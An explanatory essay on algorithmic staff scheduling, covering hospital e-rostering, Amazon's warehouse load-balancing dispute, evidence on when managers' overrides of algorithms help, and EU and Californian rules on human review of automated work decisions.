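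Electronic rosters can also expose private arrangements. A manager may let one nurse work only certain days and keep this confidential to avoid complaints from colleagues, as Drake explains in the article *In working order?* by the midwives' union, the Royal College of Midwives. The electronic system needs a record of the pattern, which colleagues may then notice. They might discover real favouritism, or resent an arrangement that the nurse needs for a reason they don't know.

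Distrust therefore seems to slow some projects but not to explain why adoption has been slow overall. Distrust depends on what the software changes for staff, and an employer can influence that by consulting them early.

### Why airlines adopted before wards and firms

Airlines had several advantages over hospitals and professional firms, such as consultancies.

| | Airlines | Hospital wards | Professional firms |
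|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Often thousands of crew under the same rules | Perhaps 20 to 40 nurses, often with local rules | Many staff, but only a few suited to each project |
| Data | A published timetable and written limits on working hours | Uncertain patient numbers and many unwritten rules | Uncertain project dates and skills that are hard to measure |
| Interchangeability of staff | High within a rank and aircraft type | Partial, because skills and teams matter | Low |
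| Cost of a bad schedule | Cancelled flights, idle crews and hotel bills | Tired staff, agency fees and risks to patients | Late projects and unhappy clients |
| Who captures the saving | The airline, whose central planners also run the software | Mainly the hospital, while ward managers do much of the work | The whole firm, while a project leader may lose a valued colleague |

Airlines also build pairings, or sequences of flights, before they assign named people to them. Much of the money at stake depends on this first step, which requires almost no knowledge of anyone's private life. A ward manager has to consider individual nurses from the start.

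Airlines can also see the cost of a bad schedule more easily than hospitals or consultancies can. If a flight has no pilot, the airline knows within minutes and can calculate the loss. When a tired nurse falls ill two weeks after a run of badly arranged shifts, few hospitals will connect the illness to the roster, and the cost appears under sick pay or agency staff. In a consultancy, managers may blame a difficult client for problems caused by assigning the wrong person.

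Since airlines differ from the others in every row of the table, the comparison can't show which advantage mattered most. Size seems not to have been decisive, because call centres also automated early and are generally much smaller than airlines. They had good data, a clear target and mostly interchangeable staff. Size can make up for some disadvantages, though. IBM had thousands of professionals to place and its own researchers to build the software, so it could take on a problem that most firms leave to managers.

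Senior hospital doctors each have a job plan that divides the week between patients, on-call duty and other work. According to HFMA's *E-rostering*, several organisations tried to put these doctors on electronic rosters and then discovered that the plans did not closely match what the doctors did. Hospitals had to establish what work the doctors were doing before they could schedule it.

### Which barriers cheaper AI lowers

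In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed at which AI's effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities, though they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. Staff scheduling illustrates their argument. Solvers could make nurses' rosters long before most wards used solvers, and the trusts that increased automatic rostering did so after years of changing rules, shifts and habits.

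The opposing case is that earlier software left too much of the work to organisations. A hospital had to pay specialists to connect payroll, translate the rules and correct the records, and then pay them again whenever something changed. Agents can now write and run code, so they can do much of this work at low cost. If setting up the ward in the earlier example cost £2,000 instead of £20,000, the ward would recover the money in about six weeks. Hospitals could then afford a separate model for every ward, so the wards would not all have to work the same shifts.

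Agents should help most with tasks whose results are easy to check. For example, a hospital can have an agent write a payroll link, then run it alongside the old process for three months and compare every payslip. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks like this and on open-ended ones. The hospital would still need to give the agent access to personal data and take responsibility for any wrong payments.

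An agent could also reduce the work of recording the rules. It could read three years of old rosters and report, for example, that nobody worked more than three nights in a row, except in August. The manager would then confirm or correct this, which is easier than writing the rules from memory. But an agent can't tell from the rosters alone why a pattern exists. Two nurses who never work the same night may dislike each other, or they may take turns looking after the same child.

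Small employers stand to gain the most from lower set-up costs. In an owner-run restaurant, one person knows the rules, makes the schedule and keeps any savings. If an agent can build and maintain a scheduling system from a conversation, it removes most of what stopped the owner from using one. The owner still needs accurate information about when staff can work, and staff may still leave if they dislike the schedule.

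Cheaper AI does less to resolve conflicts of interest on a hospital ward. It can produce ten alternative rosters in a minute, but staff still have to agree on who works at Christmas. A ward manager who expects senior managers to use scheduling rules for closer supervision still has a reason to keep some of those rules private. And if the ward is four nurses short, every roster will have gaps or overtime.

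Vendors claim large gains from newer systems. Patchwork Health writes in HSJ, a British magazine for health service managers, that its AI rostering met 98% of clinicians' requests to avoid shifts and cut unfilled shifts by 97%. The test covered a ten-week roster based on a real ward of ten clinicians. Solvers could handle much larger wards years ago, so this result is little evidence of whether managers will accept the rosters.

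The two views lead to different predictions about wards that receive capable agents but keep the same shifts, incentives and approval process. If integration was the main barrier, the share of the software's scheduled hours that managers leave unchanged should rise quickly. If adoption can happen only as fast as organisational change, managers should keep rewriting much of the roster, although each change will take them less time. The hospital studies support the second prediction, because many managers kept rostering by hand after their employers bought the software. But those systems were slower and much harder to instruct than today's agents, so the studies can't rule out a faster change now.

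## Letting managers override the algorithm

In the Dublin audit, two-thirds of respondents changed the software's draft roster by hand, and nobody measured whether the rosters got better. A manager often has information the software lacks that improves a schedule. For example, a shop manager who hears on Thursday that a coach party is coming on Saturday will rightly add people to a shift that the software planned from past Saturdays.

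But managers also change schedules without any new information. They may restore a pattern they have always used, or keep staff whom another department needs more. They also judge the same situation differently from one day to the next, which adds random error even if they favour nobody. The same manager may make both these changes and ones based on new information, such as the change for the coach party, and they will look alike in the system.

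A manager with useful information can still make a bad decision if she gives it no more weight than a hunch. Suppose the software proposes ten people for each of two Saturdays. The manager knows a coach party is coming on the first and thinks the shop will need 16. On the second, she only has a feeling that 14 would be better. If she splits the difference both times, she schedules 13 and 12. If the shop needs 16 and 10, it is three people short on the first Saturday and has two too many on the second.

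*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) on predicting demand. People gave the algorithm's advice about the same weight whether or not their own information was valuable, a habit the researchers call naive advice weighting. As a result, they followed the advice too closely when they knew something important and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. For example, a manager who knows that the forecast includes the weather but not coach bookings can adjust it for a coach booking without also adjusting it for rain.

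Algorithm aversion makes some managers intervene more than they should. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, found that managers reacted more strongly to errors by AI than to errors by traditional models with identical performance. But people can also have other reasons for not following software. In a field study of a ride-hailing platform, also in the *Management Science* overview, drivers were less likely to follow a recommended location when it contradicted their own experience of the place. That experience may be mere habit or include something the platform has missed.

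### The dispute at Amazon

Two Business Insider reports from June and July 2026, based on internal documents and messages, described Full Facility Load Balancing, software that Amazon was testing in its warehouses. It rechecks staffing about every three minutes and picks workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones.

The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). That is about $28 an hour. The pilot focused on loading packages into outbound carts, and Amazon aimed to extend it within the year to every North American fulfilment centre that uses robots. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

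*亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a summary of the July report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes managers who ignored the software's recommendations or asked engineers to switch off its automatic controls. Amazon's documents also described sites that kept more staff than the software allowed, edited time records to hide hours, or used loopholes in the system. Shortly after Amazon first tested enforcement, one warehouse manager asked for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend it.

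The managers had several complaints about the software:

- It reacted to brief dips in package volume by recommending staff cuts.
- It took people away from urgent work and stopped managers from reassigning idle workers.
- Workers could not receive new tasks while different systems synchronised.
- After some automatic staffing changes, packages kept circulating through the building instead of going through the first time.

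Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a message in which a manager asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavy man called Henry was "way better at chasing" than a small woman of 67 called Henrietta. Henry may well be faster at that task, and the software may not account for it. But the manager may also be guessing from age and size, when the warehouse could measure how fast each of them works.

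An example with invented figures shows when the complaint about brief dips is justified. Suppose a worker handles 20 packages an hour in a quiet area and could handle 35 in a busy one. Moving her adds 15 packages for each hour she works in the busy area, but if the walk takes five minutes each way, she loses ten minutes of work. She has to stay there for more than 13 minutes before the warehouse gains anything. Software that rechecks every three minutes and ignores the walking time could order many moves that reduce output, and a manager would be right to refuse them.

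The manager of the quiet area may also refuse a move that would last all afternoon. The warehouse would gain 15 packages an hour, but his area would lose 20, and his superiors may judge him on his area alone. In the messages, some managers wanted to keep workers to maintain their area's productivity, while others believed the work needed more people than the software recommended. An outsider can't easily tell these motives apart, and a manager may have both.

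Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations were not enough. One planning document argued that unless the system enforced limits, manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. Another stated, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." The company planned to restrict how far managers could depart from the recommendations and to track their changes more closely. Its measures of success for 2026 included fewer manual changes to staffing.

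Amazon's spokesman rejected the report's premise. He said the company was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions and the software only gave them better information. He said some of the quoted views came from an early planning document that did not describe the current system. He also said the Slack channel had only a few managers in it and existed to collect criticism during the pilot, and that the problems they described were neither widespread nor continuing.

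Much of this reply is compatible with the documents. A company can give managers the final say in a pilot while planning to take it away later. Amazon may also have changed those plans, and a channel set up to collect complaints can't show how often the software was wrong. The public evidence doesn't include the most important comparison, which is between results when managers changed the recommendations and results in similar hours when they followed them.

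There is a good argument for some enforcement. If managers change most of the algorithm's recommendations, the company can't measure how accurate it is, because it never finds out what would have happened if they had followed them. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) mentions a theoretical study that similarly concludes that a person who can override an algorithm, but never deliberately tests it, may never learn which of them is better.

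However, if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it would never see what the managers would have achieved. Counting manual changes doesn't show whether they improve results, because the count falls by one whether a manager gives up a harmful change or a useful one, and it falls to zero if the system blocks them all. Amazon would learn more by enforcing the recommendations in some randomly chosen hours and comparing the results with those from hours when managers can make changes.

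### Evidence from schedules, caseloads and inspections

Research on retail scheduling gives some support for letting managers override the algorithm. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) studies managers who work with scheduling software. This research also forms the first chapter of Kwon's Harvard dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), which examines how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff.

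The dissertation's third chapter suggests one way this could happen. It studies how inconsistent schedules can make employees late or absent more often, even though they may help a store match staff to demand. Suppose the software moves a cashier from her usual Tuesday morning to Wednesday evening because forecast demand is slightly higher then. A manager who moves her back matches staff to demand slightly less well, but may get a cashier who turns up on time. The override would then make up for the lack of a consistency term in the software's objective function.

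The gains from overrides are hard to measure from ordinary company records. Good managers may override more and also train their staff better, so their stores would do well even if the overrides had no effect. Managers may also change schedules mostly in unusual weeks, when sales would have differed from the forecast anyway. A convincing study needs either an experiment or something that leads managers to override without otherwise affecting the store.

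The trial in Peru's environmental agency was such an experiment, although it compared two ways of assigning cases from scratch rather than changes to a draft assignment. A manager who overrides the algorithm to move a complex case from a beginner to a veteran would be using the same knowledge that probably gave Peru's managers their advantage over the algorithm.

Inspectors who could depart from an algorithm's ranking did worse. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Kim et al., 2024) evaluated a pilot in a public inspections department that used two algorithms, one simple and one more sophisticated, to rank places for inspection. Both predicted substantially better than the department's usual method. But inspectors overrode the recommendations, partly to serve the department's other aims, and their decisions did not improve. Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 departments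 and found that all of them left inspectors considerable authority.

The results may differ because the managers and inspectors knew different things. Peru's algorithm ignored experience, which mattered a great deal and was easy for managers to see. The inspection algorithms already used the best available predictors, so inspectors had less to add about where violations were likely. If the inspectors' other aims were legitimate, the department should have included them in the ranking so it could see how many violations it would miss by pursuing them.

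### Evidence from outside scheduling

The clearest experiment on overrides is by Kesavan, who also worked on the Gap experiment, and Kushwaha. They studied an American car parts retailer whose algorithm identified slow-selling products for stores to remove. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The experiment covered more than 30,000 products.

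Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*. But the overrides raised profit by more than 23% for products new to the market. The algorithm has no sales history for a new product, while buyers hear from suppliers which parts are beginning to sell. The overall result was negative because most of the products were old.

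A scheduling manager may have a similar advantage with a new shop, a new service or a recently hired employee. In a store with five years of hourly sales data, the manager's general sense of how busy Saturdays are probably adds little to the forecast.

Kesavan and colleagues obtained a better result in a later experiment, also in car parts, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025). People adjusted the forecasts that went into the stocking algorithm, which still calculated the stock, and profit rose by 4.92% on average. Human judgement again helped more with products that had little history, and also with those that had high profit margins or came from large suppliers. The two experiments covered different decisions, so they don't prove that correcting a forecast is always better than correcting the result. A good reason it might be better is that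 managers can add what they know and leave the calculation to the software.

Managers can also make poor overrides when they accommodate other people's interests. At one retailer, managers who overrode a stocking model for company-owned stores chose less stock than the model recommended only 7% of the time, according to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. For independently owned stores, they did so 37% of the time, in line with the owners' preferences, and often left out products that would probably have sold. A ward manager under pressure from a few outspoken nurses might similarly change a roster to suit them.

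The habit of overriding an algorithm can last for a long time. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, followed a pharmaceutical company for fifteen years. Managers believed they used their statistical forecasting system extensively, but most of the forecasts came from manual overrides, which took considerable effort and often reduced accuracy.

A warehouse experiment suggests that an employer can learn from overrides without blocking them all or accepting them all. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and Van Mieghem, 2021) reports that packers at Alibaba departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had spotted a better solution, and sometimes they used a bigger box because the prescribed packing was too complicated to carry out.

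The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of these packages, compared with 29.5% without the change, and packed them 4.5% faster on average. Scheduling software could anticipate managers' corrections in the same way. If managers nearly always undo a late shift followed by an early one, and the pattern is worth avoiding, the employer can add a penalty for it to the software so that managers have fewer shifts to correct.

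In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared in tasks that required a decision. Working together improved the result when people were better than the AI and made it worse when the AI was better.

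This suggests that a person and an algorithm together won't necessarily do better than either one alone. But when both see the same information, the experiment leaves out the main reason for letting managers override a schedule, which is that they may know things the algorithm doesn't. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved enormously since. On tasks where people have no private information, their changes are probably even less likely to help now.

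People do catch some of an algorithm's errors. Chen and colleagues describe research on a child-protection hotline where a technical fault sometimes produced wrong risk scores. Staff were more likely to override the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault.

### What a review is worth

An employer can combine these effects in a short formula. Suppose a manager reviews every shift in a draft schedule. The average gain per shift is

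$$V = e\,d\,L - (1-e)\,f\,K - c$$

Here *e* is the share of shifts that are wrong, meaning a better assignment was available. The manager finds and fixes a share *d* of these, and each fix is worth *L*. She also spoils a share *f* of the good shifts, losing *K* on each, and each review takes time worth *c*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager reviews every shift the algorithm schedules, and each review costs 50 cents of her time. She fixes 70% of the wrong shifts, saving $60 each, and spoils 10% of the good ones, losing $40 each. If 10% of the shifts are wrong, her fixes save an average of $4.20 per shift reviewed (0.10 × 0.7 × 60) and her mistakes cost $3.60 (0.90 × 0.1 × 40). After subtracting the 50 cents for the review, the employer gains 10 cents per shift.

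If better software halves the share of wrong shifts to 5%, the manager's fixes are worth only $2.10 per shift, while the good shifts she spoils cost $3.80 per shift. Overall, the review loses $2.20 per shift, or $209 a week on a ward with 95 shifts. The manager is as good as before, but she has fewer errors to find and more good shifts to spoil. With these figures, a full review pays only if more than about 9.8% of the shifts are wrong.

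A manager's review adds much more value when the software directs her attention to the shifts most likely to contain errors. Suppose the software flags a fifth of the shifts as doubtful, and these contain 80% of the errors. The table gives the value averaged over all shifts in the schedule, including those she doesn't look at.

| What the manager reviews | 10% of shifts wrong | 5% of shifts wrong |
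|---|---|---|
| Every shift | $0.10 | –$2.20 |
| The flagged fifth | $2.78 | $0.94 |
| The other four-fifths | –$2.68 | –$3.14 |

When 10% of all shifts are wrong, 40% of the flagged ones are wrong, and a manager who reviews only those has few good shifts to spoil. Only 2.5% of the unflagged shifts are wrong, and if she reviews them too, she spoils enough good ones to lose almost all the improvement she made on the flagged ones.

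Employers may worry too much about errors that managers miss. Under the formula, the value of a full review would rise from 10 cents to $1.90 if the manager fixed every wrong shift instead of 70% of them. It would also rise to $1.90 if she still missed 30% but spoiled half as many good shifts.

Whether reviewing every shift is worthwhile depends heavily on how much an error costs. If a wrong shift leaves a ward without anyone qualified to take charge, fixing it may be worth $2,000 rather than $60. A full review is then worthwhile even if only about one shift in 300 is wrong. A hospital may reasonably have someone check every shift for this problem while still discouraging changes to starting times.

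An employer can estimate *d* and *f* the way the car-parts retailer did, by following some overrides and ignoring others at random. It should exclude overrides made for safety, health or legal reasons from the experiment, so that nobody has to work an unsafe shift because of it. Staffing levels are easier to test. If a manager often adds a ninth person on Saturdays, the store can toss a coin each time to decide whether to allow it, then compare sales with and without the extra person after a few months. It would need many Saturdays, since weather and chance also affect sales.

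Deciding which shifts to flag is harder. Software can flag a shift when the forecast is unusual, when an entry is old or missing, or when it has little history for the store or the employee. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, on a study of 30 million retail forecasts, concludes that planners need help deciding when to intervene and when to leave the system alone. But software can't flag a shift based on facts it doesn't have, such as that the nurse scheduled for Wednesday night has a dying parent. Managers therefore need to be able to change an unflagged shift when they learn something new, even if they don't review all the others.

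### Limiting changes and asking for reasons

Amazon's planned limit on how far managers may depart from a recommendation would prevent extreme errors but could also block the most valuable changes. In a 2009 study of sales forecasts at four companies, Fildes and colleagues found that large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. People usually had a reason for a large change, such as a promotion, but made many of the small ones for no clear reason. A limit of one extra person per shift would still allow most of the small changes but stop a manager from bringing in enough staff for a coach party.

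A limit on the number of changes fits this evidence better. If a manager can make up to five changes a week without approval, she will probably save them for shifts where she has information the algorithm lacks. Replacements for sick employees shouldn't count toward the limit, or she could run out of changes in the weeks when she needs them most.

Limiting managers' changes also needn't make them abandon the software. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. An employer could therefore make managers less reluctant to use the software by giving them modest control. Giving them control only to make them feel better would be a mistake, though, because managers who notice that their changes have no effect will trust the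 software less.

Chen and colleagues analyse the reverse arrangement, in which a person sets limits for the algorithm. In their example, a petrol station's software recommends $5.10 a gallon, but the manager knows that a nearby competitor charges $4.80 and caps the price at $5.00. If $X_a$ is the algorithm's decision and $X_h$ the manager's cap, the station charges

$$\hat X = \min\{X_a, X_h\}$$

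A shop would more often want to set a minimum number of staff and use either that or the software's proposal, whichever is larger. Suppose its tills were offline on two recent Saturdays, so the system recorded almost no sales and the software proposes three people. If the minimum is six, the shop still opens with six. The manager sets this limit once and doesn't have to review every schedule.

A manager's limit usually brings no benefit if it stays fixed while the algorithm's decisions get ever closer to the best ones with more data. The algorithm may be right that a quiet Saturday needs only four people. Chen and colleagues find that a limit can still help when the algorithm lacks information about the business, such as what competitors are doing, when its model has the wrong form, or when its data are contaminated, as with the offline tills.

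Many systems could also prompt managers to record why they made a change. The employer can then sort the reasons, see which kinds of change work well, and turn the common ones into rules or data, as Duckworth and colleagues suggested for the financial analysts' tasks. If managers give a delivery that arrives at six as the reason for twenty overrides in a month, someone should enter the delivery time in the system.

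The reasons managers record for their changes can be inaccurate. A busy manager will pick the first item on the list or, as some did under the fair workweek laws, the one that avoids extra pay. Some reasons are too personal to record, so the list needs an entry such as "personal, discussed with employee" that asks for no details. The employer should judge the changes mainly by their results and use the recorded reasons to understand the changes.

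Managers also need feedback on how their changes turned out. In an online experiment with 754 managers, described in the *Management Science* overview, only 34% let an algorithm make hiring decisions at first. When managers received feedback on their own hiring performance, the share rose to 50%. Each month, a scheduling system could show a manager that the extra people she added on Fridays had little to do, while those she added on market days were busy. She could then stop adding people on Fridays.

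Managers can instead give the software their information and leave the decision to it. Chen and colleagues cite research on the length of operations, which suggests asking people how much to adjust a prediction rather than for a complete forecast. A surgeon might know that a patient's earlier operations will add 40 minutes but not be good at estimating the total. Flicker (2025) developed a related method for stock orders, which converts a manager's forecast into a range of likely demand, corrects for typical human biases and calculates the order. In eight experiments described in the same overview, it did better than both the managers' own orders and an algorithm without their information.

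This approach works well for coach parties and long operations, which change a number in the forecast. It works much less well when a manager senses that a certain team is exhausted, because she may not be able to say which number to change.

### Explaining what a change does

A manager who moves one shift may not notice that the change leaves another worker with too little rest. Software can check the change and explain its consequences before she confirms it. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool, built with Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities. The tool helps coordinators revise the plan for technicians who travel between jobs, for example when a technician calls in sick.

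The tool treats every possible assignment, such as "Ana repairs the meter", as an argument in a debate. One argument attacks another if the two can't both hold, as when Ana and Ben are both assigned the same meter. An assignment attacks itself if it breaks a rule, for instance because Ana lacks the required skill. The tool also uses attacks to mark inefficiencies. If moving a job from the busiest technician to another would shorten the longest workload, it records an attack on the current assignment.

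A revised plan passes if none of its assignments attacks itself or another assignment in the plan. If it fails, the type of attack shows the coordinator why, for example that Ana lacks the skill or that Ben could do the job with less travel. The tool only tests moving one job or swapping two, so, like local search, it can approve a plan that a more complicated change would improve.

Leigh and colleagues tested the tool on 28 Terranova employees, who corrected faulty or inefficient plans. Each answered half the questions by hand and half with the tool. They got 54% right by hand and 74% with the tool, and their median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

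The gain in speed is large enough to matter to a coordinator with a technician off sick and customers waiting. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because a revised plan counted as correct if it passed the tool's own checks. In one question, the tool recommended a plan that was not the best. In another, a job needed two instruments that different technicians had. The tool sent people round in a loop instead of telling them to move an instrument, and only 29% of respondents gave a correct plan.

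The test compared the whole tool with working by hand, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed beyond the tool's suggestions. The tool could help a manager carry out a change correctly, but because the participants had no private information about the imaginary technicians, the test can't show whether she would choose the right change.

Explanations can help managers spot the algorithm's mistakes as well as their own. In a field experiment on loan applications, also in the *Management Science* overview, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people and algorithms deciding together did better than either alone. The combination was considerably more valuable when people used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output to spot bad recommendations. If the explanation for a cut shift is that Friday is quiet, a manager who knows there is a football match that day has a specific reason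 to overrule the software.

### Choosing among computed schedules

Software can also give people several good schedules to choose from. Two American school districts used optimisation to set school hours. These hours affect how many buses a district needs, because one bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times. They also affect when parents can go to work and how much teenagers sleep.

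In December 2017, Boston's school district announced a plan for new start times, based on an algorithm by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The plan would have started many high schools later, as sleep researchers recommend, and reduced the cost of buses. But it would have changed the hours of most schools in the city, and many young children would have started soon after seven in the morning and finished in the early afternoon. Parents protested, and the district withdrew the plan before the end of the month.

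San Francisco's school district later used a different process, in which policymakers explored thousands of schedules with a tool from Lian and colleagues (2025). All the schedules were close to the best on the stated goals. If seeing one made the policymakers realise they had an aim they hadn't mentioned, they could look for others that met it. The district adopted one of the schedules. According to the *Management Science* overview, which includes the study, the new schedule saves $5 million a year, made the people affected more satisfied, and was the first schedule change in an American school district to come from optimisation.

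Two of the researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, had also worked on Boston's plan, so mathematical skill probably doesn't explain the difference. In Boston, most families first saw the plan when it was finished and could only accept or oppose it. San Francisco's policymakers could still change their aims after seeing what those aims produced. But the two districts also had different schools, budgets and politics, and two cases can't establish that the choice among options made the difference. Netherlands Railways, where the works council also chose among computed alternatives, fits this pattern.

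A ward could let its manager choose among several good rosters. Suppose the best roster scores 500 penalty points. The software could search for three rosters that score no more than 510, obey every hard constraint and differ as much as possible in who works the weekend. The differences matter because three rosters that varied by only one or two shifts would give the manager no real choice. Whichever roster she picks will be at most 10 points worse than the best, and she can use what she knows about her staff without having to explain it.

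If none of the three suits her, she can take a particular nurse off Wednesday night and solve again, much as the consulting firm's planner could after locking Maya into a project. If the score jumps to 560 because nobody else on the ward can take charge that night, she can look for an agency nurse before she publishes the roster.

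## Human review as a protection for workers

Suppose a nurse on the surgical ward has worked five of the last six weekends, while a colleague has worked two. Even if the roster has the best possible score, she will want an explanation, a correction if there was a mistake, and someone accountable for the decision. Many employers and lawmakers keep a person involved in scheduling for these reasons, whether or not the schedules improve.

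Protecting workers can conflict with improving performance. The earlier formula for the value of a review includes only the employer's gains and losses, so it can rule out a review that would have kept the nurse from losing a weekend with her children.

A manager who wants a better roster can change it while it is still a draft, but a nurse can object only after she has seen it. Her protection therefore depends mostly on what happens after the roster is published.

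### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs to find out why the nurse got those weekends. The roster alone won't show this, because the solver set everyone's shifts together. The reviewer can mark her as off next weekend and run the solver again, as a manager can with a draft roster, to see how much worse the roster gets. The reviewer should also check her entries, since an old form may still list her as preferring weekends.

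Human review takes time. A manager who approves 95 shifts in ten minutes spends about six seconds on each. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, made the same point about people reviewing automated decisions on Gmail accounts, who "have many cases to review" (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)). To change a shift, a review must also finish before the shift starts. An answer on Monday comes too late for a nurse who has already worked on Sunday, though it may improve the next roster.

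A competent reviewer knows both the ward and the software. A reviewer who knows only the ward may accept the program's report that no other roster is possible, when the report is really the result of a rule that somebody entered incorrectly.

The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result and, where necessary, the rule behind it. A ward manager who can swap two shifts but can't change the penalty the software gives to schedules with repeated weekend shifts will face the same complaint next month.

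Finally, reviewers must be able to disagree with the software without being penalized. In its planning documents, Amazon counted fewer manual staffing changes as a success, and a manager with that target has a reason to turn down even a justified complaint. Workers also need protection from the reviewer. Some of the warehouse workers who had to appeal to managers over wrong records thought the outcome depended on staying on good terms with those managers, so someone outside the team may be a better judge.

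### Where human involvement is an exemption

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employer may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

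A manager's approval can therefore take a roster outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The nurse then loses that article's right to contest the decision, but keeps other GDPR rights, such as the right to have wrong data corrected.

Regulators and courts have narrowed this exemption. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful, and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A worker's reliability score might also be an automated decision if it nearly always determines who gets which shift, although the court's case was not about work.

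It is also unclear which scheduling decisions are significant enough to warrant human review. Losing one preferred Friday probably isn't, but a ranking that determines most of a courier's weekly income may be.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations explicitly cover the assignment of work, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside the rules, a business needs a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Clicking "approve" is not enough, though workers may find it hard to prove that a manager did nothing more.

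Where the rules apply, the business must tell workers about the technology in advance and explain its use on request. Workers can opt out of some automated decisions, but an employer that uses the technology only to assign work or set pay needn't offer an opt-out if the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. California's employment discrimination rules have no exemption for human involvement. Since October 2025, they have expressly covered both software that makes an employment decision alone and software that helps a person make one.

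### Where oversight is a duty

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and systems for monitoring workers or making decisions about their terms of work, promotion or dismissal. Software that gives the best shifts to the most reliable workers fits this description. It is less clear whether the description covers software that offers a shift to whichever qualified nurse has the fewest hours. Such software doesn't obviously use the nurse's behaviour or traits, but a lawyer could argue that her hours are one of her terms of work.

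The Act also covers only AI systems, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some traditional optimisation methods. An ordinary roster solver may therefore fall outside the Act, even though it affects a nurse's week more than many machine-learning systems do.

Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop them. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and inform workers before using the system. Workers can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. A system that only does preparatory work can fall outside the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people, for example by predicting how reliable they are.

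None of these duties applies to scheduling systems yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that year moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply. By October, only the standard on quality management was ready. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment did not change the oversight duties. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

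The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and taxi drivers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a platform can't avoid it by adding a manager who approves the output.

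Workers can ask the platform to explain and review such a decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The directive requires platforms to have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override the system, and forbids platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms and workers' representatives must together evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. A platform that finds a high risk of discrimination must take steps to prevent it, which can include changing the system or ending its use.

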